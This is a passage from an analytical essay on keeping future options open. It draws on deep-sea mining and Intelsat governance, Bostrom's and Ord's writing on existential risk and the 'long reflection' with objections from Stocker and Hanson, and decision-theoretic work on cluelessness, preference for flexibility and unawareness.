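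The second deferral came with a default that favours miners, whereas in Antarctica a deadlock leaves the ban in place. Under section 1, paragraph 15, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can require the Authority's governing Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and an application is pending, it must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan, using whatever norms exist. Under section 3, a plan recommended by the Authority's technical commission stands unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in each of its voting groups, reject it. If the Council reaches no decision within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

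Nauru, a Pacific island state where the Canadian firm The Metals Company has a subsidiary, invoked the two-year rule in 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a finished code. TRT World's *UN to accept applications from firms that want to mine ocean's floor* reported that the Authority would start taking applications, while its members planned more talks on whether they could delay approving them. By March 2026 the Council still hadn't approved any mining, and its members still disagreed about liability and how to share benefits, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reported another postponement in July. blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reported that the Authority's 172 members then ended their annual session without a code, and that more than 45 countries now want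 a moratorium.

The United States has never joined, even though the 1994 Agreement reserves a Council seat for the country that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force. The US law on seabed mining, passed in 1980 and intended as an interim framework while the Convention was under negotiation, is still in force. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) revised the regulations under that law to let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day, for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. Parts of that area overlap with areas the firm's other subsidiaries hold under exploration contracts with the Authority, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The company expects NOAA to decide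 by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The Authority has been investigating whether those subsidiaries broke their contracts. It now faces two of its contractors in the Seabed Disputes Chamber's first contentious case, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) analyses. American pressure has also made others think they have less time. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, used to say that the code might take several more years, but in March 2026 she called for one by the end of the year, partly in reaction to Washington, according to Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*. An environmental campaigner told Grist that finishing the code wouldn't bring the unilateral miners back. If that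 is right, hurrying the code would leave the Authority less time to deliberate without stopping those miners.

### Intelsat: starting on interim terms

Intelsat, a multilateral project to build the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under interim agreements that left the permanent terms for later. Its members started negotiating definitive agreements in 1969, and these came into force in 1973. MacAskill uses Intelsat as his example of a successful temporary commitment, and writes that the limited duration helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This is plausible, since the Americans were far ahead in the technology and a permanent agreement in 1964 would have fixed the other countries' terms when they had the least bargaining power.

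The project had two advantages that a division of the asteroid belt would lack. Satellites wear out, so early decisions about equipment didn't last long. An international telephone call needs someone at each end, so even the leading country gained by keeping its partners. A country that could mine an asteroid alone would have no such reason to renegotiate.

An interim rule is also temporary only in name unless something makes the parties renegotiate it. Intelsat's interim period lasted about nine years. The American seabed law, also interim, has lasted 46 and now provides a way around the system meant to replace it. A drafter has to choose which parties to trust with the advantage during a delay. If a temporary rule continues until everyone agrees on a successor, those who benefit from it can stall. If it lapses on a fixed date, the advantage passes to those who would do best with no rule.

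### Which agreements kept the choice open

| Agreement | What states did | What happens if they do nothing more | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty and Madrid Protocol | Froze claims, later banned mining | The freeze and the ban continue | Both remain in force |
| Outer Space Treaty | Barred national claims, left resources unclear | Each government acts on its own reading | No claims to the Moon, a dispute about what miners may own |
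| Intelsat | Began work on interim terms | The permanent terms remain unsettled | Definitive terms came into force after about nine years |
| Moon Agreement | Promised a regime once mining was near | No regime, and no restraint on outsiders | Few parties and no regime |
| Law of the Sea, Part XI | Wrote detailed rules, then replaced many with principles | Miners can apply without a finished code | No code, and an American permit decision pending |

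The Antarctic agreements kept both questions open, since states can still divide the continent or mine it if enough of them agree. The Outer Space Treaty also kept the question of territory open, but it left resources to whoever reaches them first, and the Moon Agreement did not change that. The choice about the seabed is still open, though perhaps not for much longer. Intelsat left its members' terms open while they went ahead with the work.

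The successful agreements all imposed obligations from the start, without waiting for anyone to declare a technology ready. They also included the few states that could have wrecked them: twelve in Antarctica, two superpowers in space, and the United States in Intelsat. None of these states stood to gain much soon by defecting. Nobody could make money from Antarctic minerals in 1959 or govern territory on the Moon in 1967.

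It is hard to tell how much credit the drafting deserves, because states often had little incentive to do what the treaties restricted, and that could explain much of the record. Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially in the four decades since 1982, even though the United States rejected the rules, probably because mining was unprofitable. But a lack of incentive can't be enough to make a treaty succeed. In 1979 lunar mining was even less profitable than Antarctic mining, and the Moon Agreement still failed to bind the states that mattered. The American permit will be a better test than the older cases, because the United States is capable of seabed mining, remains outside the treaty and now has a company willing to go ahead.

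Five famous treaties are a poor basis for a general rule. They leave out arms control, where the temptation to cheat was much greater, and all negotiations that ended without a treaty. They also aren't independent, since many of the same governments negotiated the Moon Agreement and Part XI during the same decade and put the idea of common heritage into both. All five concern remote places or expensive equipment, which makes cheating slow and fairly easy to detect.

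States also had plenty of time. They took three years to replace the Antarctic mining convention with a ban, and four to rewrite the seabed rules while no mine was operating. They have since spent about a decade on the mining code. A treaty that promises to settle a question when the need arises will work only if the need arises slowly enough to allow negotiations that long.

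## Survival and the long reflection, 2002 to 2021

When governments froze claims to Antarctica or put off rules for lunar mining, they postponed one question at a time. Between 2002 and 2020, a few philosophers at Oxford developed a case for postponing the much larger question of what humanity should do with its whole future. They first argued for survival, and later described how the survivors should use the time.

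### From survival to option value

Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk". In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted the possible catastrophes into four classes. In a bang, life goes extinct suddenly. In a crunch, people survive but never develop much further. In a shriek, an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a small part of what would have been desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation slowly and permanently loses the things people value.

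Whimpers are a problem for any policy of waiting, because they can happen without anyone choosing them. Bostrom imagined future minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Some of them, the "hobbyists", spend part of their resources on things they enjoy that earn them nothing. Minds without hobbies grow faster and crowd them out. A society could tax those minds to protect its hobbyists, but it would then be outcompeted by societies that didn't. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. If he was right, people might have to settle the question of world government early to keep many other choices open.

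To act on this, Bostrom proposed a rule called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it only as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because nobody can rule out a cosmic accident that destroys everything tomorrow, anyone who followed maximin would have to assume the end was coming and enjoy the time left. Maxipok also treats all okay outcomes alike, so people can follow it without agreeing on which good future would be best.

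Following it could still require drastic action. Bostrom thought trial and error useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. He described a case in which self-replicating machines could soon destroy the biosphere and a few countries refused to restrict the technology. If persuasion failed, he wrote, other states should use force, even if the holdouts had attacked nobody. He meant the restrictions to last only until somebody had built a defence.

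A year later, Bostrom (2003) argued that because galaxies last for billions of years, settling them a little later would lose only a tiny fraction of what people could do with them, whereas extinction would lose everything. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The arithmetic is easy to check if value builds up evenly over time, since 10 million years is 1% of a billion. But it includes only the time lost, and a delay does more harm if a rival uses it to take the resources or if enforcing it requires a police state.

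Bostrom made the argument about option value in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He suggested that we might be confused about what is valuable, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best ends. Suppose a perfectly reliable genie offered to grant humanity any one future, and everybody agreed on which to ask for. Humanity might still choose a future that looked ideal but was in fact dismal. Bostrom therefore argued that there is great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, our ability to recognise value and shape the future accordingly.

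He said this would require much better judgement, to foresee what each option would bring, and better global coordination and more technology, to give humanity more options. Humanity must also avoid corrupting its values along the way, or it won't want to choose well. The order matters too, because civilisation may not survive if somebody discovers an easy way to cause enormous destruction before the world can coordinate.

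On Bostrom's view, keeping options open doesn't mean standing still, because some ways of waiting use up the options they are meant to preserve. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. It could hover for a while by burning less fuel, but it would then fall, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

It is difficult to combine Maxipok with ignorance about values. People can recognise extinction from the facts alone, but, as Bostrom acknowledges, they need a value judgement to call a surviving civilisation dismally flawed. Some cases are easy, such as a few miserable people in a wrecked ecosystem who never use the great technology they have. Others are harder. Bostrom thinks it might be a catastrophe to rule out radical changes to human biology for ever, and he expects people to disagree about such changes. He advises avoiding an outcome if it might be bad and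 certainly wouldn't be good, but plenty of people think human enhancement might be either. So people who follow Maxipok must answer some of the questions they hoped to leave to their successors. (In 2026 Forethought objected to Maxipok for a different reason, arguing that people can also influence the far future in ways that have little to do with existential risk.)

### A long pause for thought

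*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews from 2018 in which William MacAskill described a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable before settling the stars or building civilisation in one particular way. He imagined 10 billion people working on the problem for 10,000 years. For a civilisation that might last billions of years, he said, that would be like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

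MacAskill wanted so much time because intelligent, morally serious people have been badly wrong before. Aristotle justified slavery by arguing that some people couldn't have good things in life without it. MacAskill expects later generations to find equally bad mistakes in our own views. He therefore thinks that during the reflection people should leave as much as possible open to change, including their method of answering moral questions. He also thinks they should build up things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as knowledge, empathy and cooperation.

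MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred that they offer arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least at first. He also considered dividing the universe equally among everyone alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He thought this might turn out pretty well, but if moral questions have correct answers, many owners might not find them.

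Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made the long reflection the second of three stages in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The first is existential security, in which existential risk is low and stays low. In the third, humanity fulfils its potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch about the book, Ord said that people in the second stage would have to decide how to govern a growing number of planets and whether all humans should keep sharing certain qualities. They might also need a constitution to keep separate civilisations from going to war. He pictured a public conversation that anyone could join, while many people got on with other things.

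Proposed lengths for the long reflection differ by a factor of several thousand. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* cites Ord for "centuries (or more)", a 2019 research agenda by Hilary Greaves and colleagues for perhaps tens of thousands of years, and Wei Dai for thousands or millions of years. MacAskill suggested in the second of his 2018 interviews that it might take a million years.

A longer reflection requires a much safer world before it begins. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, or about 1 in 550 per year if the risk is spread evenly. The table shows the highest yearly risk that would still give humanity a 90% chance of reaching the end of the reflection.

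| Length of the reflection | Who suggested it | Yearly risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years ("centuries") | Ord | 1 in 2,800 |
| 10,000 years | MacAskill, in one interview | 1 in 95,000 |
| 1,000,000 years | MacAskill, in another | 1 in 9.5 million |

If the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of today's level, humanity would have about a 58% chance of lasting 300 years and practically no chance of lasting 10,000. The shortest reflection in the table requires cutting the risk to about a fifth of its present level. A 10,000-year reflection requires cutting it to less than 1/170 of that level, which would presumably take far more intrusive institutions.

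### Can the survivors change their minds?

The simplest reason to put survival first is that extinction rules out every other choice, whereas people who survive can reconsider. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, quotes MacAskill's 2014 version of this argument, which is that if humanity continues to exist, it can always let itself go extinct later or, more realistically, reduce its population considerably. This is Arrow and Fisher's argument about wild land, with extinction as the permanent step. The argument appeals most to people who aren't sure that the future will be good, because it gives them a reason to protect it anyway. Extinction might not be quite permanent, since another intelligent species could evolve in the several hundred million years that the Earth should stay habitable, but nobody could choose that.

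Rozendal objects that survival creates option value only if the survivors can change course and would want to. A bad future is unlikely to contain people who are powerful, coordinated and altruistic enough to end it. The futures people fear most are those whose rulers are indifferent or malicious, or where nobody is in control. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (Winston, 2023) reprints a 2018 passage in which Lukas Gloor had already made the same point. Gloor wrote that leaving the decision to our descendants ensures that they act on worries about suffering "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed".

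Suppose someone thinks that if humanity survives, a good future worth 100 and a bad one worth −100 are equally likely, and that extinction is worth 0. On average, survival is then also worth 0. If people in a bad future could always recognise that it was bad and end it, the −100 would become 0 and survival would be worth 50, all of it option value. But if only people in good futures could change course, they would have no reason to, bad futures would continue, and survival would again be worth 0.

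If the people in a bad future have probability *q* of ending it, survival is worth 50*q*. At *q* = 5% that is 2.5, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains only 0.025. Making good futures one percentage point likelier at the expense of bad ones gains about 1, roughly 40 times as much, even if humanity has only an even chance of surviving. Winston similarly concludes that nobody should try to increase the risk of extinction, but that some effort should go into improving the future survivors would have. More optimistic people don't need the argument from option value, because someone who thinks that 80% of futures in which humanity survives are good already values survival at 60.

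How low *q* is depends on how long the bad future lasts. Terrible regimes have often fallen, so the chance of correcting a bad century may be fairly high. But a future stays terrible for a million years only if nobody corrects it, and the longest-lasting futures contribute most to the total. Distance also makes correction harder. In another passage that Winston reprints, Anthony DiGiovanni notes that if people settle other stars before they have reflected together, their descendants may be too far apart to coordinate.

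The example understates the argument in one way, because it leaves out decent people who are making a serious mistake. Aristotle was willing to listen to arguments and was still wrong about slavery. Suppose one in five surviving futures is like this, worth 30 as it stands and 100 once its people discover the mistake. The ability to correct it adds 0.2 × 70 = 14 to the value of survival.

Most of the option value probably lies in cases like this one. That value depends on people being willing and able to learn, so it is a stronger reason for reflection than for survival alone.

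Even careful reflection might start from the wrong values. A reader commenting on Winston's post imagines machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips and first reflect at length on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. The reader fears that humans might likewise reflect for a long time and still endorse harsh punishment, or accept great suffering for the sake of other goods.

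This criticism applies only partly to Bostrom's version. He wants humanity to be inclined to use its powers wisely, and under Maxipok a permanent dystopia is a catastrophe, as extinction is. The objection is strongest against people who assume that if humanity survives, it can choose. Gloor also grants that some option value remains, because our descendants will know more about the world and might find that we had misjudged which futures were dangerous.

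### Stocker's and Hanson's objections

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker doubts that humanity could reach the long reflection without first making the decisions it was supposed to consider there. His main example is nuclear war, because people understand the technology fairly well and the danger comes from politics. Eliminating that danger might require a global government, or one dominant state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to have either is the kind of question meant for the reflection. Pandemics and AI may require similar political changes.

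Stocker finds the same problem with human enhancement. MacAskill suggested that intellectually augmented people might take part in the reflection, though they would presumably be discussing whether to augment people at all. Stocker accepts that later generations may be able to repair some early mistakes, such as environmental damage, but he doubts that they could undo changes to human nature or certain political reforms.

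His next worry was that the reflection wouldn't last. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and many of those people would have to give up things they wanted, such as new technologies, for the sake of descendants more distant from them than the pyramid builders are from us. Stocker quotes Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian radical, who objected to treating living people as "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". Much longer lives might help, since more people would then see the end of the reflection, but whether to extend lives that far is another question the reflection would have to settle.

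Some groups would also gain by breaking the halt. If the first to explore the galaxy could keep most of it, each group would have a selfish reason to leave early, and a stronger one if it expected others to do the same. Stocker concludes that if everybody knew this, the halt could not last to its end. That is too strong as a general rule. The Antarctic freeze has lasted more than 60 years, although there has been little to gain by breaking it and 60 years is short compared with 10,000. Stocker thinks that only authoritarian institutions could hold back everyone with a reason to leave, so the institutions meant to protect the choice might end up making it themselves.

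He also doubted that there was an answer to find. More thinking time helps with pure mathematics, but philosophers work from the problems and pressures of their own societies. Aristotle defended an institution that his society relied on, and philosophers during the reflection might do the same. Stocker followed Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, in thinking that some genuine values can't be combined. Athens and Sparta, for example, each had virtues that the other had to do without. If so, no amount of reflection would produce one best way to live. He also asked why people would ever stop if they enjoyed 10,000 years of collective philosophy.

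The economist Robin Hanson made a broader argument in October 2021. Stocker had concentrated on a few momentous decisions, but Hanson pointed out that ordinary life produces irreversible change all the time. Within a few decades, many similar small choices add up to changes that would be extremely expensive to reverse, such as dependence on cars, which nobody voted for. To prevent all such change for centuries, a government would have to control far more than it would to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thought that anything this powerful should be called a world government.

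Hanson expected such a halt to change people's values as well. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussion would get used to it, and many would come to see it as the right way to live. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever. Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe too, since his definition includes cases where humanity survives but never develops its potential. Hanson did accept that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to consider especially important steps.

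### What the replies answer

An EA Forum post concludes from the two critics that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open conflict so often that it may not make sense to treat them as separate stages. Ord had already allowed for some overlap. In passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord says that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until the world is secure, and that people should explore them while still working on security. They would not have to finish the reflection before acting, but would need only enough confidence in the broad shape of their aims before each step that might be irreversible.

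Ord expects life and progress in most areas to continue during the long reflection, which answers the complaint that 500 generations would have to put their lives on hold. He compares the reflection to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries alongside everything else. But the comparison also supports Hanson. During the Renaissance, Europeans adopted printing and conquered much of the Americas, and nobody could have reversed either a century later. If ordinary progress continues during the reflection, so does the gradual, unplanned change that Hanson described.

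Overlap also doesn't fully solve Stocker's problem about the sequence of decisions. If preventing nuclear war requires a new political order, people must think about that order before they create it, and they may have decades at most to do so. The long reflection on the most urgent questions would then be ordinary politics informed by better philosophy. Ord said in another interview that today's political discourse is very poor. He hopes for a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, and thinks reaching it would take very great effort.

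Another reply is that the reflection could be short. Stocker considered this the best counter-argument to his claim that races and politics would break the halt. By one estimate, all the humans who have ever lived have performed about 10<sup>36</sup> mental computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10<sup>42</sup> every second. If moral questions can be solved by computation, such a machine might settle them within days. A short reflection would require less sacrifice and leave less time for rivals to defect or values to drift. It would also require much less security, as the table of yearly risks shows.

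Stocker answered that someone would first have to build the computer, and that humanity could make the fatal mistake while building it. The builders would also choose which questions to ask it and which answers to accept. MacAskill's preference for AI systems that advise people and leave the judgement to them would help with this, but it would slow the reflection to the speed at which people can judge arguments. If good ways of life really are incompatible, as Berlin argued, a faster computer could reveal this sooner but could not reconcile them.

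The most promising reply is that security may need only a few rules. In *The Precipice* Ord guesses that the world could become safe with only the binding international constraints needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. He admits that this would still lock in a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe. But people could make that commitment very hard to overturn without making it permanent, as they do with constitutions. The Madrid Protocol has kept the question of Antarctic mining open in this way for nearly thirty years, without settling much else about how the world should be run.

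If Ord is right about the minimum, Stocker's argument is much weaker, because a few prohibitions would leave most questions about enhancement, space and values undecided. But the minimum depends on the technology. Countries can watch for nuclear weapons partly by tracking rare materials that are expensive to produce. If a few people with ordinary equipment could build something as destructive, Bostrom thinks each state might have to monitor every significant group or individual in its territory. That would be a heavy constraint, and whoever ran the monitoring would have a large advantage in the discussion that followed.

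MichaelA adds, as a further reason for hope, that a humanity able to reach the long reflection would already have learned a good deal about stopping reckless actors. That seems likely, but free people might not be able to live with those methods for centuries. He concedes that probably nobody has a detailed account of how to keep the risk low enough for long enough.

Hanson worries that the reflection might never end, and whether it does depends partly on its rules. As with Intelsat's interim terms, a halt that continues until people agree to end it favours those who like it, while one that lapses on a set date favours those who want to leave. Ord suggests requiring a large supermajority for steps that would close off many other options, which protects against haste but gives more power to people who would never take such steps. People would have to choose among these rules before the reflection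 began.

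## Whether deep uncertainty favours keeping options open, 2016 to 2026

When people don't know what their actions will do or what is worth wanting, it seems natural to commit to as little as possible. Arrow and Fisher proved a version of this for an owner of wild land who knows the relevant probabilities, but nobody knows them for the next million years. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that political and economic experts often forecast badly, that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, and that nobody has a proper record of forecasts for more than a century ahead. Tarsney still finds a robust case for longtermism if people maximise expected value and are willing to rely on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, but this assumes that a rational person can give every relevant possibility a precise probability. Without that assumption, it is much less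 clear that ignorance favours flexibility.

### When unknown effects cancel out

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), begins with someone helping an old woman across the road. This slightly changes when they both get home and delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people then conceive a different child from the one they would otherwise have had, and everything that child does is partly a result of the help. These effects are far larger than the benefit to the old woman, and they don't fade with time.

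An act's unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, though usually not in fact. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, but it is as likely to be positive as negative. Similarly, for every story in which helping a woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless, because the decision can then rest on the foreseeable effects alone.

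Greaves's defence relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. This principle contradicts itself if applied without limits. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the chance of a red cover is a half, but if you divide them into red, blue, green, yellow and so on, the chance is much lower. She thinks a restricted version must still be right for cases like the old woman's, where each story has an exact mirror image.

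Complex cluelessness arises when people have specific reasons to expect an act to make the far future better, other specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving away bednets to protect against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children the nets save, but saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and that could matter more than the direct benefit. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight.

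Most proposals to keep options open resemble the bednets case more than the old woman case. A moratorium on asteroid mining might give states time to agree on fair rules, or it might leave the asteroids to whoever ignores it. Each possibility has its own mechanism and evidence, so nobody can simply assume the two are equally likely.

### A comparison with no verdict

Some philosophers think that a person with evidence like this should have imprecise credences, meaning a set of probabilities rather than a single one. In the earlier numerical example, committing now is worth 28 and waiting is worth 50 − 140*p*, where *p* is the chance that others impose the bad outcome first. Suppose the evidence rules out any *p* below 5% or above 30%, but doesn't favour any value in between.

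Waiting is then worth 43 at one end of the range and 8 at the other, so it is better than committing at some probabilities and worse at others. At the midpoint, 17.5%, waiting is worth 25.5, which slightly favours committing, but the evidence doesn't support the midpoint any more than it supports 10%.

A small extra benefit from waiting doesn't break the deadlock. A benefit of 5 would make waiting worth between 13 and 48, but committing would still be better at some probabilities. The benefit would have to exceed 20 for waiting to be better at all of them. Narrowing the range of probabilities could be easier. If inspections made any *p* above 15% unreasonable, waiting would be worth at least 29 and would be better at every remaining probability.

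Greaves compares three rules for choosing in such cases. A liberal rule, which philosophers call maximality, allows any option that no alternative beats under every probability assignment, so here it allows both waiting and committing. A restrictive rule forbids any option that an alternative beats under even one probability assignment, so it forbids both. On the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. Greaves tentatively prefers the third because it best explains why people find these decisions so uncomfortable. *Maximal Cluelessness* applies maximality to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. It concludes that many of their cause rankings are in tension with maximality once they admit how little they know about indirect effects.

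None of the three rules gives extra weight to the flexible option. The liberal rule may even strengthen the charge of evasion, because a government permitted to choose either option will probably continue what it is already doing.

Greaves and MacAskill don't say whether rational people may have imprecise credences, meaning a range of probabilities instead of a single one, but they doubt that any reasonable range is wide enough to defeat longtermism. By their estimate, $100 spent on bednets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which $100 spent on reducing risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives in expectation. They concede that this is less clear than the same claim about a single best estimate. Their claim is also about money for safety work, and the range for a moratorium could be much wider, because a moratorium can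 fail in ways that leave the world worse off.

Greaves herself questions how deep the problem goes. She notes that people choose careers, have children and give up caffeine despite competing reasons they can't weigh precisely, and most of them manage without paralysis. That is a fair point about ordinary life, but someone who picks the wrong career usually finds out within a few years, whereas the people who choose a constitution for the solar system will never learn how it turned out.

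### Valuing a menu

Even people with precise probabilities have to decide which options are worth keeping. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Kreps assumed that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and that options which add nothing to a small menu also add nothing once the menu grows. Anyone whose preferences fit this pattern behaves as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes and valued a menu by

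value of a menu = E[the worth of the best item on it, given one's tastes at the time]

Suppose our successors are equally likely to prize wilderness or new communities. If they prize wilderness, an untouched Mars is worth 10 to them and a settled one 2. If they prize new communities, an untouched Mars is worth 4 and a settled one 8. On average, guaranteeing an untouched Mars is worth 7, guaranteeing a settled one is worth 5, and leaving the choice to them is worth 9. The gain of 2 over the better guarantee resembles quasi-option value, except that the successors learn about their own tastes rather than about the land.

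Kreps's theorem describes people who already like flexibility, but it can't show that they are right to. The same behaviour also fits very different states of mind. Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that anyone who never minds having a larger menu can be modelled as an extreme pessimist about their own future tastes.

Kreps later reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies, which makes it attractive to longtermists. A hiker can sensibly pack a penknife without listing what it might be for. But *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the model to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. For them, a larger menu can be worse than a smaller one. A dieter, for example, may choose the restaurant that serves no dessert.

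The value of a civilisation's options also depends on whose preferences we use to measure it. If some of our possible successors would enjoy cruelty, then allowing it makes the set of options more valuable by their standards. People who object to this have to judge the options by other values, such as their own, or by what is really good, if anything is. They are then no longer leaving the whole question to their successors.

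### Why counting options fails

One way to avoid judging the options is to count them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked what follows from three plausible axioms:

- Any two menus with a single item offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two different items offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

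Together with consistency across comparisons (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B as C, then A ranks at least as high as C), these imply that freedom of choice is just the number of options, so an extra item always makes a menu better. The menus {a} and {c} tie, so adding b to both means {a, b} ties with {b, c}. The menus {b} and {d} also tie, so adding c to both means {b, c} ties with {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ties with {c, d}, and the same steps work for larger menus.

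Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle naive. Under it, a choice among a thousand permanent prison states that differ only in the colour of the guards' uniforms offers more freedom than a choice between two flourishing civilisations. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Salvador Barberà, Walter Bossert and Prasanta Pattanaik, recounts the economist Amartya Sen's objection to the first axiom. Sen imagined going home from the office either by walking normally or by hopping on one leg. He thought it absurd to say that a person who is only allowed to hop is as free as one who is only allowed to walk.

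Jones and Sugden had earlier proposed counting an addition to a menu only if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already there. This deals with the thousand prisons, but it conflicts with Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a flourishing world to a prison. Adding the flourishing world to a menu containing only the prison must then increase freedom, while adding the prison to a menu containing only the flourishing world must leave freedom unchanged. Both additions produce the same two-item menu, so the flourishing world alone must offer more freedom than the prison alone. Under the axiom, however, the two offer equal freedom. Longtermists should presumably give up the axiom, since they care greatly about which future humanity gets stuck with. But then they can no longer compare menus without comparing the futures on them.

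Having an extra option can be harmful if the chooser might pick it by mistake or somebody else might misuse it. Suppose civilisation is worth 100, and a new technology would raise this to 110 if everyone used it well. If there is a 1% chance that somebody instead uses it to cause a disaster worth −2,000, the expected value falls to about 89. The technology is worth having only if the chance of disaster is below roughly 0.5%. If 100 people could each cause the disaster independently, each person's chance of doing so would have to be below about 1 in 21,000. Anyone who wants to keep good futures available may therefore have to remove some dangerous options permanently.

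### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have overlooked the benefits of science and might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. People today could be making similar mistakes. Anthony DiGiovanni calls the underlying problem unawareness and argues that it leaves impartial altruists with no justification for preferring any action to another.

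A longtermist might answer that people should keep options open precisely because there is so much they haven't thought of. Critics who press the unawareness argument don't accept this, for reasons that build on one another:

1. Keeping options open helps the far future only if our successors will make it better, and by enough to outweigh any harm the policy does along the way. Whether they will depends on such things as whether digital minds can be conscious and what other civilisations exist, and probably on questions that nobody has asked yet.
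2. People who aren't sure that human survival is good might aim only to prevent permanent tyranny. But almost anything that makes tyranny less likely also changes the risk of extinction, so the doubt about survival carries over.
3. Making our successors wiser or richer has the same problem, because it is good only if it is good for those successors to exist and hold power.
4. Even if open options are valuable, a given policy may fail to preserve them. A campaign to warn people that AI could bring total power might attract the people who want it.

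The critics add that the unknown effects don't simply cancel out. New technologies have often had more unforeseen harms than unforeseen benefits, which is a reason to expect bad surprises from acting. But people may also notice arguments for caution more readily than arguments for action, so the arguments for caution may deserve less weight. Nobody knows how to weigh these two considerations against each other, which makes this another case of complex cluelessness.

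Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can handle unawareness within ordinary decision theory by adding a "catchall" possibility that covers everything they haven't thought of. Discovering a new possibility may later change people's estimates, but this doesn't make it irrational to act on their best current ones. The argument requires only that some known option does enough good, even if nobody has thought of the best option. Greaves and MacAskill say their figures already allow for unawareness.

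The catchall still needs a value. Suppose a policy does 10 better than its alternative in the cases people can list, and those cases have a probability of one half. If the policy does *x* better in the catchall, its overall advantage is 5 + 0.5*x*, which is positive only if *x* is above −10. Someone who can say only that *x* lies between −100 and 100 can't tell which policy is better. Experience with unforeseen consequences might narrow the range, but no past case shows what happens over a million years. On this point the critics seem right that the catchall includes the problem in the calculation without solving it.

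Greaves and MacAskill also suggest paying for research, or saving money until someone finds a good way to use it. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, with the last payments due after 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. A fund like this keeps options open, although its value depends on what later trustees do with it.

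The best reply to the critics may be *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026), which compares committing to an action now with gathering information first and then choosing. As in Arrow and Fisher's model, the later chooser can still take the original action, so they will end up with something they rank at least as highly. But this argument needs no probabilities. If the later chooser is better informed and shares our aim of doing good impartially, their ranking is evidence about which choice is better. We can rely on it without knowing what they will learn, just as a patient can trust a doctor's advice without following the reasoning.

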